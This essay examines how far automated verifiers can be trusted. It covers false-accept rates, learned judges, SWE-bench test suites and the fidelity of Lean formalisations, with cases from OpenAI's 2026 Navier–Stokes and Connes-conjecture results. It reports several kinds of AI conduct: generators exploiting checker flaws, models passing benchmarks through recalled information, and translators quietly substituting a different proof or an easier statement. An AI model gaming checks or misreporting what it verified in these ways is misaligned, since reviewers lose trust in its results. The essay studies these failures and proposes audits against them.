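Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are true, so that p = 0.01, and let s = 0.95. The verifier passes 950 of the true claims. If f = 0.001, it also passes 99 of the 99,000 false ones, and about 91 per cent of the claims that passed are true. If f = 0.01, it passes 990 false claims, and the share drops to about 49 per cent. For the share to reach 95 per cent, f must be about 1 in 2,000.

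The value of s matters much less than that of f. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works through the same case with s = 0.90 and f = 0.01 and gets 47.6 per cent, about a point lower. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a pass multiplies the odds on a claim by s/f, provided that the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's. Since s can't exceed 1, a pass can be strong evidence only if f is small. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99, and with f = 0.001 a pass multiplies them by 950.

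If s and f are equal, a pass leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, and if f is larger, a pass lowers it. This can happen when a language model writes the tests for a program and gets some of the expected outputs wrong. In the simplified model in *CVeDRL* (2026), a wrong program fails only if the test is correct and runs the faulty part of the code. If a test has a 50% chance of running that part, a pass raises the probability that the program is right only when more than two-thirds of the tests are correct.

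Here p is the reader's confidence in a claim before the check, not how often the claim is true. The share of similar claims that turned out true is often her best guide to p. The value also depends on which claim she means. Many mathematicians expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be true long before November 2026, but few would have expected any particular announced proof to be correct. The kernel checks the announced proof, so the low p applies to the claim that this proof is correct, not to the hypothesis itself.

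### Routine and surprising claims

With s fixed at 0.95, the same verifier leaves a reader with very different probabilities, depending on how likely the claim was at the start:

| Probability before the check | After a pass, f = 0.1 | After a pass, f = 0.01 | After a pass, f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A programmer who checks small, routine changes may be working in the bottom row, where passes are almost always right, and may conclude that the verifier is excellent. If she then gives it a supposed solution to a famous open problem, she moves to the top row. A pass there deserves much less trust, even though the verifier hasn't changed, because false claims are so common that even the small fraction that pass can outnumber the true ones.

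For Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent's verifier, which read proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them. They found fundamental flaws in 137 and judged 63 (31.5 per cent) technically correct, but only 13 (6.5 per cent) answered the question Erdős had meant, which is what most readers would have taken a pass to mean.

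These figures also give a rough floor for f. If the agent had no right answer to any of the other 488 problems, it passed a wrong answer on 137 of 625 problems, or 22 per cent. Any right answers among the 488 would raise the figure. The figure is a rate per problem, and the agent may have made several attempts at each.

### Many attempts at one claim

Suppose a claim is false, f = 0.001, and a generator makes 1,000 independent attempts to prove it. The chance that the verifier rejects them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. Anyone who sees only the successful attempt should therefore use 0.63 in the formula instead of 0.001. With p = 0.01, the pass then raises the probability of the claim to about 1.6 per cent instead of 91 per cent, even if the search always finds a passing proof when the claim is true. Keeping the risk at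 one in a thousand over the whole search would require f to be about one in a million.

Independence here means that the verdict on one false proof has no bearing on the verdict on the next, which isn't true when a bug causes the errors. If a bug makes the checker accept any proof of one false claim in a thousand, the average f is still 0.001. But 1,000 attempts at a single false claim are no more likely to produce a pass than one attempt, because either all of them pass or none do. However, if the bug affects that claim, running the check again will never reveal the mistake.

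Search becomes more dangerous when the checker's fault depends on how an attempt is written and the generator can learn from the verdicts. Its attempts are then no longer a random sample of wrong proofs. Once it finds a wording or a trick in a definition that the checker wrongly accepts, it can reuse it, and the false-accept rate on its output may climb towards 1 while the rate on ordinary mistakes stays the same. For this reason, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* treats a good average on a fixed set of examples as too weak a guarantee for a sequence of decisions in which each may depend on earlier ones.

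Something similar happens without any deliberate search. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. The likely explanation is that a weak model's wrong programs tend to fail at once, while a strong model's are nearly right and fail only on inputs that the original tests leave out. Both models are now old, but the same explanation applies to newer ones.

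Developers often let a model try a problem repeatedly until an answer passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false accepts limit what this can achieve, whatever the computing budget. Iyengar derives the exact curve. If p is now the chance that a single attempt is right, and q = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that it passes, then the probability of submitting a right answer within N attempts is

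[ps / q] × [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ].

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves the original formula. With p = 0.01, s = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the probability is about 9 per cent after 10 attempts and 42 per cent after 100, and it never exceeds 49 per cent. Further attempts raise the chance that something passes without making a pass any more trustworthy.

### Checking part of a long output

So far the verifier has examined the whole of whatever it judged. A reviewer of a long report may have time to check only a few of its statements, and Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what a clean result tells her about the rest. Suppose an output contains n claims, and the reviewer picks b of them at random and passes the output if all b hold up. If k of the n claims are false, the chance that she misses every one is

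q = C(n − k, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. Bańka and Chudziak call the probability that the whole output is reliable, given that it passed, the *predictive value of pass*. It is p / (p + (1 − p)q), the same formula as before with s = 1 and q in the place of f.

An author can weaken such a check by adding true claims. If an output has ten claims, two of them false, a reviewer who checks five at random misses both false ones 22 per cent of the time. If the author adds 70 true claims, she misses them 88 per cent of the time. If the odds that the output is reliable are even before the check, a pass raises the probability to 82 per cent for the short version but only to 53 per cent for the padded one.

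Bańka and Chudziak tested this on FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or not by texts and tables, and repeated the padding test on FEVER, which uses only text. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable outputs and ran 20 random audits on each output. On FEVEROUS, padding the outputs from 10 to 80 claims raised the overall pass rate from 61 to 94 per cent, while the predictive value fell from 0.820 to 0.532. The FEVER figures were almost identical. The simulation was almost bound to match the formula, because the labels stood in for a perfect verifier and the audits were random. It confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real AI-written reports contain a few hidden errors, or how well real reviewers spot them.

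The study also derives how much checking a reader needs to do. She should accept an output only if its predictive value is at least L / (V + L), where V is her gain from accepting a reliable output and L is her loss from accepting an unreliable one. If L is four times V, the threshold is 0.8. With two false claims and even starting odds, reaching that threshold takes 5 checks for an output of 10 claims and 40 for an output of 80. A threshold of 0.9 takes 7 and 53. When only a few claims are false, she needs roughly (n/k) ln(1/q₀) checks to hold the risk of a miss at q₀, where n is the number of claims and k the number of false ones. For a given k, the number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the number of claims.

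Padding affects people who sample definitions from a large formal library to see whether they mean what they should. It doesn't weaken a kernel's result, because a kernel checks every line.

### Error rates of learned judges

Learned judges have measured values of f far above 1 in 2,000. Iyengar analysed eight language models' verdicts on a Llama model's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1 per cent of the right answers and 50.7 per cent of the wrong ones. A pass from such a judge raises the probability that an answer is right from 50 per cent to 65 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so taking a majority of nine verdicts didn't help and accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single verdict did. Judges that share errors in this way are also poor checks on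 each other.

Newer judges are better on average but can still do badly where right answers are rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that leading models correctly judged more than 90 per cent of the proofs in one benchmark. GPT-5 then graded 48 proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all of which contained critical errors. It accepted seven, so f was about 15 per cent and every pass was wrong. Majority voting over five judgements didn't fix this, though two problems are a small sample.

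*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports worse results on problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. Nearly every leading model used as a judge gave 0.9 out of 1.0 to solutions that used invented algebraic facts to reach the required conclusion. On another flawed problem, judges took marks off solvers who had correctly found a counterexample. A judge that favours what a question assumes is least useful for checking whether that assumption is true.

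Some published figures measure something other than the false-accept rate. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that human experts confirmed 67 to 83 per cent of the research-level proofs that a learned judge had accepted. This is the probability that a proof is right after a pass, which would change if the same judge graded easier or harder proofs. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60 to 65 per cent of the mistakes made by its three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. This gives the balance between false accepts and false rejects, but not the rate of either.

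Language models used as judges also reject correct work. *ProofPatch* (2026) used a language model to decide whether formal statements matched their informal originals. The model judged 84.5 per cent of 1,487 statements correctly and missed about 13 per cent of the unfaithful ones. On 143 graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 as unfaithful, but only 40 of them were. That leaves at most 103 faithful statements in the set, and the model wrongly rejected 38 of them, or at least about 37 per cent.

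### Error rates of test suites

The most closely studied test suites belong to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults and feature requests from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads a description of the problem and writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests.

In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues looked for wrong patches among those that had passed the original tests. They used a language model to write tests for parts of the code that the original tests never ran. They then had it create plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. One problem required the program to convert a database password into text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, the stronger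 tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8 per cent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated from a sample checked by hand that 11.0 per cent of passing patches were wrong. The two figures may differ partly because of the agents and partly because some of the new tests are too strict, although Yu and colleagues tried to loosen any that rejected valid alternatives.

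Again, 19.8 per cent is the share of passes that were wrong, and f is higher. If each of the 30 agents tried all 500 problems, they made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those failures were wrong, and so were the 2,184 passing patches that the stronger tests rejected, then the original tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, which makes f about 36 per cent. Most passes were still right only because the agents solved most of the problems correctly.

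Some of the solutions that failed were correct, however. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, mostly of a kind that leads tests to reject correct solutions. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so a valid solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

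OpenAI audited only problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent rate of flawed problems does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of the successor benchmark, estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were broken. It distinguished tests that were too strict from tests that let incomplete work through. Human reviewers chose letting incomplete work through as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of tasks, and an agent-assisted review did so in 4.1 per cent.

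False rejects have little effect on the probability that a claim is true after a pass. In the first example, with p = 0.01 and f = 0.001, a reader would still be about 83 per cent confident after a pass even if the verifier rejected half of the true claims it used to pass. False rejects matter more after a failure. A claim that starts at 90 per cent still has a 31 per cent chance of being true after a verifier with s = 0.95 and f = 0.01 rejects it. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong and 4 as incomplete. A student who gets either verdict on a routine exercise has good reason to check the translation.

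A model can also pass strict tests by recalling details that the problem description leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required. The patch may have been good, but its pass was poor evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems, which is what people infer from benchmark scores.

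*Bounded Loops* (2026) says that anyone who measures a verifier must report both its false-accept rate and its false-reject rate. A verifier can score zero on the first by rejecting everything, or on the second by accepting everything.

### Where the false-accept rate comes from

Measuring f requires a set of artefacts or claims known to be wrong from a source other than the verifier. In the studies above, that source was experts, answer keys or stronger tests. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a statistical method for evaluating language models with unreliable judges, and it likewise estimates each judge's error rates from examples with known labels. If another automated verifier supplies the labels, its reliability must be established in turn.

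The collection must also be large. *QED* (2026), a system for writing proofs on open problems, produced 214 candidate proofs in one configuration. Its learned verifier accepted 17, and experts confirmed all 17. At most 197 of the candidates were therefore wrong, and a verifier with an f of 1.5 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing none of 197 wrong proofs. That f is 30 times the maximum of 1 in 2,000 for the surprising claim. To rule out an f above 1 in 2,000 with the same confidence, one would need to test the verifier on about 6,000 wrong proofs and see none passed.

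The wrong examples should also resemble the case at hand, and such examples are hardest to get for the claims that matter most. Researchers can plant errors in good proofs, but these may be easier to catch than errors produced by a search. Nobody has thousands of false proofs, each millions of lines long, to test a kernel on. The number theorist who wants an f for the Riemann proof must estimate it from much shorter proofs, or argue from how the kernels work that f is very small.

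## Whether the thing checked is the claim that was made

A verifier that never accepted a false statement could still mislead a reader if it checked the wrong statement. *Fidelity* is the match between a claim and the artefact checked to verify it. A very small mistake in writing the formal statement can destroy this match.

### Two mistakes that Lean accepts

Suppose an author claims that the square numbers are bounded, meaning that some number is at least as large as every square. The claim is false, but she writes this in Lean:

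```
theorem squares_bounded : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ c : Nat, n * n ≤ c :=
  fun n => ⟨n * n, Nat.le_refl (n * n)⟩
```

Lean correctly accepts the theorem. The formal statement begins "for every n there is a c", which allows a different c for each n, so the proof picks c = n². To express her claim, it should have begun "there is a c such that for every n", as in `∃ c, ∀ n, n * n ≤ c`, which nobody can prove. The two formulas differ only in the order of their *quantifiers*, the phrases "for every" and "there is".

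Experts make this mistake too. Thomas Hales led Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 (about 74 per cent) of space. Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi note in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that Hales bounded the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In 2017 a reader pointed out that this c depends on the arrangement, whereas the intended statement has one c for all arrangements. The mistake did little damage, because c/r still shrinks to zero as r grows for any single arrangement, so the conjecture about the whole of space still holds.

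A formal statement can also go wrong because of a default value. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library supplies a default where a mathematician would say "undefined". The function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of an author who defines n as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because n = n + 0 for every natural number n. If a translator writes this definition with `sInf`, Lean sets n to 0. The author then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean accepts this as a theorem about r = 1, although the author's r is undefined.

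### Statement fidelity and argument fidelity

Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if what it establishes matches the claim in its objects, hypotheses, conclusion, order of quantifiers and every number, and if everything the claim names exists. The theorem about squares fails because of its quantifiers, and the theorem about r fails because it names something that doesn't exist. An artefact is *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning.

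A machine-checked proof can keep the original statement but replace the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who took this result as confirmation that the theorem is true would have been right, but someone who took it as confirmation of her own proof would have been misled.

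Bastounis and colleagues attribute such replacements to how these systems work. The system revises its Lean text until the kernel accepts a proof of the given statement, but that test does not compare the proof's reasoning with the original. If the original proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another AI model then spent 17 hours producing a Lean version, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI described the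 Lean files as formalisations of the results in its written paper.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. One difference concerns a lemma about functions F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. N takes the rate of change of a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order m reach. The two versions of the bound are:

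- written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that may depend on m. The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs break F into waves with frequencies k. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and each further derivative of F that one controls gains a factor of the same size. Four extra derivatives, less the one that N⁻¹ uses up, leave terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, and the sum of these over all frequencies is finite. The Lean proof works with fourth powers instead of cubes, so it needs a fifth derivative.

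The Lean lemma is therefore weaker than the written one. This doesn't affect the main theorem in Lean, because F has derivatives of every order there and the kernel accepted all the later steps with the weaker bound.

The other, larger difference is in a bound that both proofs use to show that two solutions of a certain problem must be the same. The bounded quantity involves the difference between the solutions' pressures. The written bound depends only on B, a measure of how much the velocities differ within a region. The Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The written proof cites a theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators, together with an inequality that brings in A. In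 one respect the Lean result is stronger, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, while the written one holds only at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

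If the Lean check supports the paper's conclusion but not its individual lemmas, it is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether blow-up is possible, but less useful to someone studying the written proof. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. To the extent that this belief rests on the Lean check, it has less support than it seems to.

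There was also a dispute about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. The Clay Institute's official wording allows a solution in which an external force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind the equations without it. In September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. OpenAI's result matches the official wording, so comparing the Lean files with that wording would not have revealed that the result doesn't answer the question many people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem".

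### Ten results and 218 definitions

When an AI writes the formal statement as well as the proof, a reader must also check every definition the statement uses. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a Lean proof. The results came from Astra, then OpenAI's next major language model, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI put the statements in twelve short, separate files so people could read them without the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1.

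Those twelve files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written for the purpose. A file on arranging points on spheres has 60 definitions for four theorems, while the files on two other results have three definitions each. A result on the difficulty of a problem used in cryptography has its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP, a standard class of computational problems. If its definition of NP is wrong, the theorem may be true but irrelevant to cryptography.

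Using a definition from Mathlib would let a reader rely on the many people who have already examined and used it. The count of 218 doesn't show how many of these notions had a Mathlib version that OpenAI could have used. It also gives a trivial abbreviation the same weight as a difficult concept, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge. Still, the measurements show that a short file can take an expert days to check.

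Kallel and El Louadi contrast this release with an earlier result from OpenAI. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a short version of the argument, which they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Other mathematicians could read and judge it. Kallel and El Louadi think one of the August results fell into dispute because it lacked such readers. Two cases can't establish this, as they admit, and the results may also have differed in how hard they were to check.

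### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The disputed result concerns groups, which are abstract systems of symmetries. Each group has an associated von Neumann algebra, and two different groups can have the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if the groups satisfy two conditions. The first, called ICC, requires the group to be infinite and every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, or counterparts under the group's own symmetries. The second is a kind of rigidity called Kazhdan's property (T). OpenAI's model constructed two different groups with the same algebra and gave a Lean proof that both satisfy the conditions.

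A day later J. L. Nielsen published a critique, which 梦晨 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*. Nielsen said he had traced all 37,000 lines of code and found that one of the groups satisfies neither condition. In his view, the lemmas about ICC concern a transformed version of the group and leave out some elements that matter. He conceded that he had not checked from the code whether the other group is ICC. He also wrote his objections in Lean and reported that they compiled without errors.

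Lean had accepted both sides' work. The two developments do not contradict each other if they define different groups, but Lean's kernel cannot check which of them, if either, defines the groups in OpenAI's paper.

Kallel and El Louadi take no side in the dispute. They report that OpenAI's formal theorem includes ICC as an explicit condition and defines it in the standard way. They believe a reader still couldn't settle the dispute from the theorem's statement alone, because the dispute is about whether the lemmas apply to the groups that OpenAI's model constructed. But a kernel checks that each lemma applies where the proof uses it. If the definitions are right, the formal groups are a counterexample, even if the accompanying paper describes them badly. Nielsen's complaint about ICC could then show a failure of argument fidelity, but the conjecture would still be false.

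The definitions deserve more suspicion. The statement is 223 lines long and contains 22 local definitions, including one of property (T). That definition covers only the group's actions on infinite-dimensional spaces in the same "universe" as the group. (Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes.) Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this restriction matters. It should be harmless for a countable group, because the relevant behaviour already occurs in spaces small enough for the lowest universe. A specialist needs to check all 22 definitions in this way, and in late August Kallel and El Louadi could find no public record that any had.

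By late August a mathematician at OpenAI had publicly rebutted the critique, and other readers had found an apparent error in its group theory. Nielsen's stated institution seemed to exist only as a website, and his text looked machine-generated. At least three machine-generated counterexamples to the conjecture were in circulation. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) presents a counterexample and states that OpenAI's construction gives infinitely many groups with the required properties. MathWorld, an online reference work, reports OpenAI's family of groups as an established result, though it cites OpenAI's own paper. Nielsen had not conceded by mid-September, when a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted his abstract as still calling the conjecture open.

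The conjecture is therefore probably false, and the critique is probably mistaken. If an expert in von Neumann algebras read the 223 lines and confirmed them under their own name, that would support this conclusion better than most of the evidence so far.

### An audit of published proofs

Disputes like this one attract attention because the theorem is famous. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, audited 635 ordinary machine-written proofs from two systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. The proofs answer problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics in which each problem has an informal and a formal statement. Their software makes four checks:

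- It lists the axioms behind each proof, which also exposes unfinished steps.
- It searches for forbidden tactics.
- It tests the negation of the statement for counterexamples.
- It scores how closely the formal statement matches the informal one.

Every proof passed the check on axioms when the audit allowed proofs to rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Under a rule that excluded the compiler, eleven of Kimina's 197 proofs failed and all 438 of DeepSeek's passed. But the matching score marked 15.2 per cent of the statements in DeepSeek's test set as misaligned. Most of these mismatches probably came from the benchmark, which supplies the formal statements.

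Yang and colleagues note that their rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found. This is encouraging, but two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different statements. Yang and colleagues' score also comes from a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, and it may miss swapped quantifiers, which can change what a sentence means while hardly changing its wording. The score is probably better at estimating how many statements in a large set are wrong than at identifying which ones.

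They also looked for the proofs that a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, had released for the same benchmark. The files contained only the problem statements, with `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof, in place of each proof. 梦晨 mentions another audit that produced 4,833 findings across five widely used Lean benchmarks. The findings, all of which had passed machine verification, included false statements, theorems with no content and unsound axioms.

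### Can a machine judge fidelity?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which argues that there are limits to proving programs correct. A derivation shows only that one formal object follows from others. It therefore cannot establish that a formal object matches something outside the formalism, such as the behaviour of a physical computer. Kallel and El Louadi apply this argument to mathematics, where the thing outside the formalism is a question as mathematicians understand it.

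Kallel and El Louadi describe what they call the *grounding regress*. Suppose we want a mechanical check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The check can only compare formal objects, so we need a formal version of Q, S′. We must then ask whether S′ expresses Q, which is the same kind of question. They conclude that a machine cannot check this kind of fidelity even in principle, and that the regress always ends in a human judgement.

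The argument shows that nobody can *prove* fidelity, but not that a machine cannot *judge* it. It assumes that a mechanical check must compare two formal objects, but a language model can read the ordinary words of Q directly. The model's judgement is fallible and no derivation supports it, but the same is true of a mathematician's. The regress has to end in a judgement by a person or a machine, and only testing can show how reliable that judgement is.

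Kallel and El Louadi could reply that any such test depends on correct pairs of informal and formal statements, and that people choose those pairs. This is true, because human usage determines what a sentence means. But students also learn from examples that other people chose, and they then judge new statements competently.

The evidence on how well AI checks meaning is mixed so far. The learned judge in *ProofPatch* missed about 13 per cent of unfaithful statements. Meta's project to put 26 textbooks into Lean left most checks of meaning to AI. Meta reported that it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Bastounis and colleagues recount that a member of the Lean community examined them and said that none was accurate.

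Yet Bastounis and colleagues also used ChatGPT on the Navier–Stokes proof. It took just over three minutes to describe each discrepancy and point to the relevant lines of code, and their manual comparison supports what it reported. Because they had told it which passages worried them, the experiment shows that a model can locate a real mismatch but doesn't measure how often it would report one that doesn't exist.

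### What the undecidability theorem shows

Bastounis and colleagues also give a mathematical argument against a perfect AI translator. It generalises the example of the number that is not a sum of two others. The argument concerns polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n and x₁, …, xₖ, where k is at least 9. For each polynomial, n* is the least natural number n, if there is one, for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution x₁, …, xₖ in natural numbers. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every such polynomial, whether n* exists.

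The proof uses the fact that for any computer program there is a polynomial that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. The number n* then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. If we had an *oracle* for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given program stops on a given input, we could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. We would find n* if it existed, but otherwise we would search forever. The theorem states that no better method works for every polynomial, even with such an oracle.

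Definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" lead to harder problems, and no finite level of difficulty covers them all. Bastounis and colleagues informally call faithful translation harder than "any computational problem" for this reason. They mean translation by a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or the answer "this cannot be translated". No such translator is possible, because to choose between these answers for the text about n*, it would have to determine whether n* exists.

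The theorem is about a method that would work for every text, so people or machines may still be able to check a particular one. For the sum of two numbers, one line of reasoning is enough. A translator may also answer "undecided", as Eigner and colleagues' procedure allows. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, unless people can solve problems that no algorithm can.

A translator might avoid the difficulty by including the existence of n* in the claim, as in "there is a least such n, and for this n the equation holds". If n* doesn't exist, this statement is false and the kernel will reject every attempted proof, so the translator doesn't need to know whether n* exists. Whether the translation is faithful depends on an old dispute about language. Bertrand Russell thought that a sentence about "the least such n" asserts that there is one, while Peter Strawson thought that it only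 presupposes this. Bastounis and colleagues side with Strawson when they treat the claim as untranslatable if n* does not exist.

The theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either. Anyone comparing the two bounds can see that one has m + 4 and the other m + 5, so OpenAI's models did not need to solve an undecidable problem to keep them the same. More likely, nothing in the process rewarded the models for matching them.

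### How to check fidelity

Eigner and colleagues based an audit procedure on these failures. Its main steps catch different mistakes, and the procedure fits well with Kallel and El Louadi's advice about definitions.

Before any tool runs, someone copies out the claim word for word, lists its objects, quantifiers, hypotheses, conclusion and presuppositions, and records whether the author's argument matters or only the result. The claim may then change only with a person's approval. This catches the quiet replacement of a hard claim with an easier one. For Navier–Stokes, someone would have had to write down whether an external force was allowed.

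Importing a definition from Mathlib, where other people have vetted it, removes the risk of a private definition that differs from the usual one. But Mathlib functions such as `sInf` can still return default values, so an auditor also needs a proof that every object in the claim exists. In the example of the two numbers, asking for that proof would expose the mistake, because no such proof is possible.

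An auditor translates the formal statement literally back into words, without seeing the builder's reasoning, and compares the result with the frozen claim. The theorem about squares becomes "for each n there is some number at least as large as n²", which doesn't say that the squares are bounded. This also catches a wrong word. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that reads "odd" as "prime" and produces a true theorem about infinitely many primes. They warn that the translation back can be unfaithful too. A language model may describe the theorem that would make sense there instead of the one that was written.

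To perturb the hypotheses, the auditor changes one hypothesis, constant or piece of data and runs the check again. If it still passes where the change should have mattered, the check never used that item. For example, the proof about squares still works if the auditor replaces n² with any other function of n, so the theorem does not depend on any property of squares. Changing m + 5 to m + 4 in the Navier–Stokes lemma would break its Lean proof as written and draw attention to the extra derivative. This step misses the mix-up of "odd" and "prime", because the theorem about primes does depend on their being prime.

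If a claim could be true on one reading and false on another, the procedure checks both as separate claims, as it did with the maximum of 0.37. The author then chooses the one she meant, which prevents an AI from picking whichever reading is easier to confirm. She chooses because she has the authority to decide which claim she is making, not because she is a better judge than a machine.

Each claim receives one of five verdicts: "faithful", "proof changed", "statement changed", "undecided" or "not proven". If several apply, the procedure reports the most serious. It ranks a changed statement as worse than a failed proof because readers will mistake it for an answer to the original question. The main Navier–Stokes theorem would count as "proof changed", assuming its formal statement matches the official one. Eigner and colleagues have not yet measured how often the audit finds mistakes, and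 in their worked example they stopped before running it.

Kallel and El Louadi want journals to require that a named person with the right expertise read each formal statement, and to credit that person. OpenAI's record for the ten August results lists the review status as "agent-reviewed".

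## The regress of verifying the verifier

Suppose an expert has read the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and confirmed that it means what it should. The number theorist still relies on Lean's kernel, and a sceptic may ask why she trusts it. If she says that another program has checked the kernel, he will ask why she trusts the other program. The grounding regress was about what a formal statement means, but this one is about whether the checker works. As an argument, it runs like this:

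1. A verdict justifies a belief only if the reader is justified in trusting the verifier.
2. To be justified in trusting the verifier, she needs grounds for thinking it reliable.
3. Those grounds come from some source, such as a test, a proof or an expert, and she must be justified in trusting that source too.
4. The same demand then applies to whatever supports that source, and so on without end.

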